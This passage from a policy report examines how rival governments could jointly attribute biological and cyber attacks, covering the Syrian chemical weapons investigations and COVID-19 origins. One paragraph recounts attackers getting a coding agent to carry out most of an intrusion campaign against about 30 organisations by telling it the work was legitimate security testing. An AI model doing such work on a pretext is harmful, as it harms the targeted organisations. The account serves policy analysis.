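| Work | First guess correct | Correct laboratory among ten guesses |
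|---|---|---|
| Nielsen and Voigt, 2018 | 48% | 70% |
| Alley and colleagues, 2020 | 70% | 85% |
| Winning entry in a contest, results published in 2022 | About 82% | About 95% |

These scores come from tests on laboratories whose other work was in the software's training data. If there is an even chance that the attacker's laboratory is in the collection, the highest first-guess score in the table would fall to at most 41 percent. A secret weapons laboratory is especially unlikely to have deposited its plasmids with Addgene. The software might also do worse on a whole virus than on a plasmid, and an attacker who copied another laboratory's published design could make that laboratory look guilty. The method may help investigators decide where to look first, but the evidence it provides is much too weak to justify retaliation.

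### Evidence after a cyberattack

Investigators of a cyberattack compare its code with earlier malware and trace the servers, payments and accounts behind it. AI makes code a weaker clue, since a model can write in almost any style and many attackers now use the same automated frameworks. But an attacker who uses a hosted model leaves records with the model's developer, which may include every request, its time, and how the attacker paid.

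Anthropic used such records in a November 2025 report. The company had noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and found that hackers were using its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. They broke into a few. The hackers had told the AI that it was helping with legitimate security tests, and Anthropic estimated that it did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Anthropic closed the accounts, warned the victims and said with "high confidence" that the hackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group.

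Beijing denied involvement and objected to accusations made without evidence. Some Western security researchers also complained that Anthropic had published almost no details they could check, such as the addresses of the hackers' servers. Anthropic's logs probably show the attack in detail, but Anthropic is an American company that favours stricter chip controls on China. That gives Beijing some reason to distrust the company's account, and an excuse to reject it even if it is correct.

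Americans face the same problem with Chinese accusations. In April 2025 police in Harbin named three people they said were US National Security Agency employees who had hacked the Asian Winter Games. The police also published too little evidence for outsiders to check the claim.

Handing over Anthropic's logs would reveal how it detects misuse and might expose data stolen from the victims. A neutral expert could instead examine the logs on the company's premises and confirm what the accounts had done. That still would not prove who employed the hackers. Evidence of that might come from American intelligence agencies, which would be even less willing than Anthropic to share what they have.

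When an attacker runs a downloaded model on a private computer, the developer has no records of its use. Investigators may find the model and its files if they seize the machine, or get billing records if the attacker rented chips. In a biological case, they would lack the conversations in which someone planned the attack, which might be the best evidence of intent. The model's origin is also weak evidence of where the attacker came from, because anyone can download a Chinese model. An American official under pressure to name a culprit might still treat the use of a Chinese model as evidence against China.

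### The joint investigation in Syria

Rival powers once set up an international body to assign blame for attacks, during the Syrian civil war. Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons in 2013 under a deal between the United States and Russia, but chlorine attacks followed. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the global ban, could establish that someone had used a chemical weapon but had no mandate to say who.

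On August 7, 2015, the UN Security Council unanimously created the OPCW–UN Joint Investigative Mechanism to fill that gap. According to the Syria Justice and Accountability Centre's *UNSC Passes Historic Resolution but Overlooks Justice*, this was the Council's first mandate to assign blame for violations of international law in Syria, and Washington and Moscow had spent months negotiating it. The American ambassador told the Council that "pointing the finger matters". Her Russian counterpart agreed that the question of who had used the weapons needed an answer, while China's representative insisted on respect for Syrian sovereignty, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution 2235 (2015)* (2015).

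The investigators could not compel anyone to cooperate. They named a culprit only when they had sufficient "credible and reliable" evidence, and left a case open when they did not. The totals below combine the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism's *Fourth report* (2016) with its later findings.

| Finding | Cases | Weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Syrian government responsible | 4 | Chlorine or a similar chemical in three, sarin in one |
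| Islamic State responsible | 2 | Sulfur mustard |
| Not enough evidence | 5 | – |

By October 2016 the mechanism had issued its first findings against Russia's ally Syria, blaming Syrian forces for three attacks. Russia still joined a unanimous vote the following month to renew the mechanism's mandate for another year.

#### Khan Shaykhun

The sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun on April 4, 2017, killed about 100 people. Three days later, before any international investigation, the United States fired missiles at the Syrian airbase it believed the attack had come from. After that, a finding against Syria would also help justify the American strike on Russia's ally.

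The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism's *Seventh report* (2017) sets out the case that the Syrian government carried out the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun. Experts concluded that a bomb dropped from an aircraft had most likely made the crater from which the sarin spread, and Syrian aircraft had been nearby at the time. The strongest physical evidence came from samples of a sarin ingredient that the OPCW had kept when it removed Syria's chemical stockpile in 2014. A laboratory found that impurities in these samples matched traces from the site, so the ingredient used in the attack had very likely come from Syria's stockpile.

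The Russian Federation (2017) objected that the investigators had never visited the town and had relied on bomb fragments that unidentified people had collected. It argued that others could have copied Syria's sarin, because Syria had declared its formulas to the OPCW, and pointed out that hospital records showed that 57 of 247 patients had arrived before the attack.

Some of these objections were fair. The investigators had themselves reported the odd admission times without explaining them, and had acknowledged that the fragments were weaker evidence because nobody had documented who handled them. They had not visited Khan Shaykhun because an armed group on the UN's terrorist list controlled it and someone had already filled the crater with concrete. But anyone copying the sarin would have had to reproduce its impurities too, and a copy would not explain the evidence of an aerial bomb.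 Ethiopia's representative also had doubts, and concluded that the investigators should do more work.

Russia instead ended the investigation. It vetoed a renewal on October 24, two days before the report on Khan Shaykhun came out, and another on November 16. A Russian-backed alternative won only four votes, and the next day Russia vetoed even a 30-day extension (Sanders-Zakre, *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe*, 2017). China abstained on both the October 24 and November 16 votes, while saying it firmly opposed chemical weapons (China Daily, *Security Council fails to adopt US-drafted resolution on chemical attacks probe*, 2017).

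In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted, over Russian opposition, to create a new team to investigate chemical attacks in Syria that no single country could veto. Its fifth report, OPCW (2026), found "reasonable grounds" to believe that a Syrian helicopter had dropped chlorine near a hospital in October 2016, more than nine years earlier. The team had full access to Syria for the first time only because the government it was investigating had fallen in December 2024.

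The Syrian case suggests that rivals can agree to a joint investigation while its outcome is uncertain, and even accept some unwelcome findings. Russia stopped cooperating when a finding threatened its interests more seriously. An American–Chinese team might therefore work well when investigating a terrorist group that neither power protects, but it could easily collapse if the evidence implicated a Chinese contractor or an American ally.

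### The UN mechanism and the origin of COVID-19

The UN Secretary-General can send investigators to examine an alleged biological attack without the Security Council's approval. The General Assembly established this mechanism in 1987, and any UN member that presents convincing evidence can request an investigation, according to the German peace research institute PRIF (2026). In July 2026, the mechanism's roster listed 649 qualified experts (UNODA, *The Secretary-General's Mechanism*, 2026).

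The mechanism has investigated chemical attacks, including one in Syria in 2013, but never an alleged biological one. The UN tested it in a full-scale field exercise in Berlin in 2022 and has since trained experts with INTERPOL. Investigators need the host country's permission to enter. Their main task is to establish whether an attack took place, so their findings might not identify who was responsible.

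Russia calls the mechanism's 1990 rules outdated and wants to change them. The United Nations' *Secretary-General's Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons* (2022) lists China among the sponsors of a draft resolution on the mechanism, with Russia, Belarus, Nicaragua and Venezuela. The rules may well need updating after more than 35 years, but a revision that gave governments more control over investigations would remove the mechanism's main advantage, its independence from the Security Council.

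The Biological Weapons Convention also lets a state seek an investigation by complaining to the Security Council. Russia tried this in 2022, alleging that the United States was supporting military biological work in Ukraine. Its draft resolution would have given a commission four weeks to investigate and report. Only Russia and China voted for it; the United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. A UN official told the Council that the convention's members had never agreed on how such an investigation should work (Global Issues, *UN still sees no sign of biological weapons in Ukraine*, 2022).

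Investigators can struggle to get evidence when they depend on a government that the findings might embarrass, as the inquiry into the origins of COVID-19 showed. Early in 2021 a team of 17 Chinese and 17 international experts studied the outbreak in Wuhan. They called a laboratory accident an "extremely unlikely" cause, but the head of the World Health Organization (WHO) said the team had struggled to get raw data and that the theory needed more investigation. That July China rejected a WHO plan for a second phase that included audits of laboratories.

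In June 2025 a WHO advisory group found that most of the available evidence suggested COVID-19 had spread naturally from animals, but said it could not rule out a laboratory leak. China had not given the group the genetic sequences it wanted from hundreds of early patients, or enough information about the animals sold in Wuhan's markets and safety at the city's laboratories. American intelligence agencies have reached different conclusions, several of them with low confidence.

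A government may resist inspections out of pride or fear of blame, so Beijing's refusal doesn't prove that it is hiding a laboratory accident. Some of the evidence may no longer exist, so even full cooperation now might not settle whether an accident occurred. To investigate a future attack, the two governments would have to agree on access and on preserving samples before either had something to hide.

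### What joint forensics would expose

Experts have suggested several ways for governments to prepare for joint investigations, but each would reveal something that one of the governments might prefer to keep secret.

| Proposal | What it would help to establish | What it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reference database | Which known strain or malware resembles the attacker's | What defence laboratories hold, and what each side knows about hackers |
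| Joint exercises | Whether both sides reach the same answer from the same evidence | How skilled each side's investigators are |
| Neutral laboratories | Whether a sample or file is what the victim claims | Patients' data, or files from victims' computers |
| Agreed evidence standard | How much proof an accusation needs | No secrets, but a rival could hold a government to the standard |

A shared database of pathogens would have the greatest scientific value but would be the hardest to agree on, because a full list of strains could reveal what a defence laboratory was studying. Each government could leave out its most sensitive strains, and those might be the ones that mattered after an attack. A safer version would copy the OPCW's precaution in Syria. Laboratories would seal samples under joint supervision and keep them in their own country, and investigators would open them only after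 an attack. The two governments would still have to trust each other to seal every strain.

Joint exercises are the easiest place to start. Experts from both governments could invent an outbreak or a cyberattack, plant false clues in the evidence and compare how each side's team reached its answer. There would be no real victims, no real government would be under suspicion, and each side could hold back its most secret methods. An exercise could also include invented AI usage logs, so that both governments would know which records to ask companies to keep.

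Neutral laboratories already exist for chemical and biological samples. The OPCW has a network of approved laboratories, including some in the United States, China and Russia. Investigators can send parts of the same sample to several of them without saying where it came from, which makes it harder for one government to bias the result. *10th UNSGM Designated Laboratories Workshop 2025* (2025), from the Swiss government's Spiez Laboratory, notes that courts may use such results years later, so careful records matter from the start. No comparable network examines cyberattacks for rival governments, and companies would hesitate to send their customers' data to one.

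An agreed evidence standard would reveal the least, but the Syrian case shows that it may achieve little alone. Russia voted for the mechanism in 2015 and again in 2016, after seeing how it weighed evidence, but rejected its conclusions in 2017. A better standard would settle in advance the points Russia later disputed, such as when investigators may reach a finding without visiting the site and how they should treat evidence with no record of who handled it.

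Governments can also argue endlessly over whether a finding is reasonably worded, as SIPRI's *Chemical and biological security threats* points out. Washington and Beijing could avoid some of this by letting the investigators publish their report, including any disagreements among them, without needing either government to approve the text. Either government could still reject the findings, but it would have to explain why its own experts had signed them.
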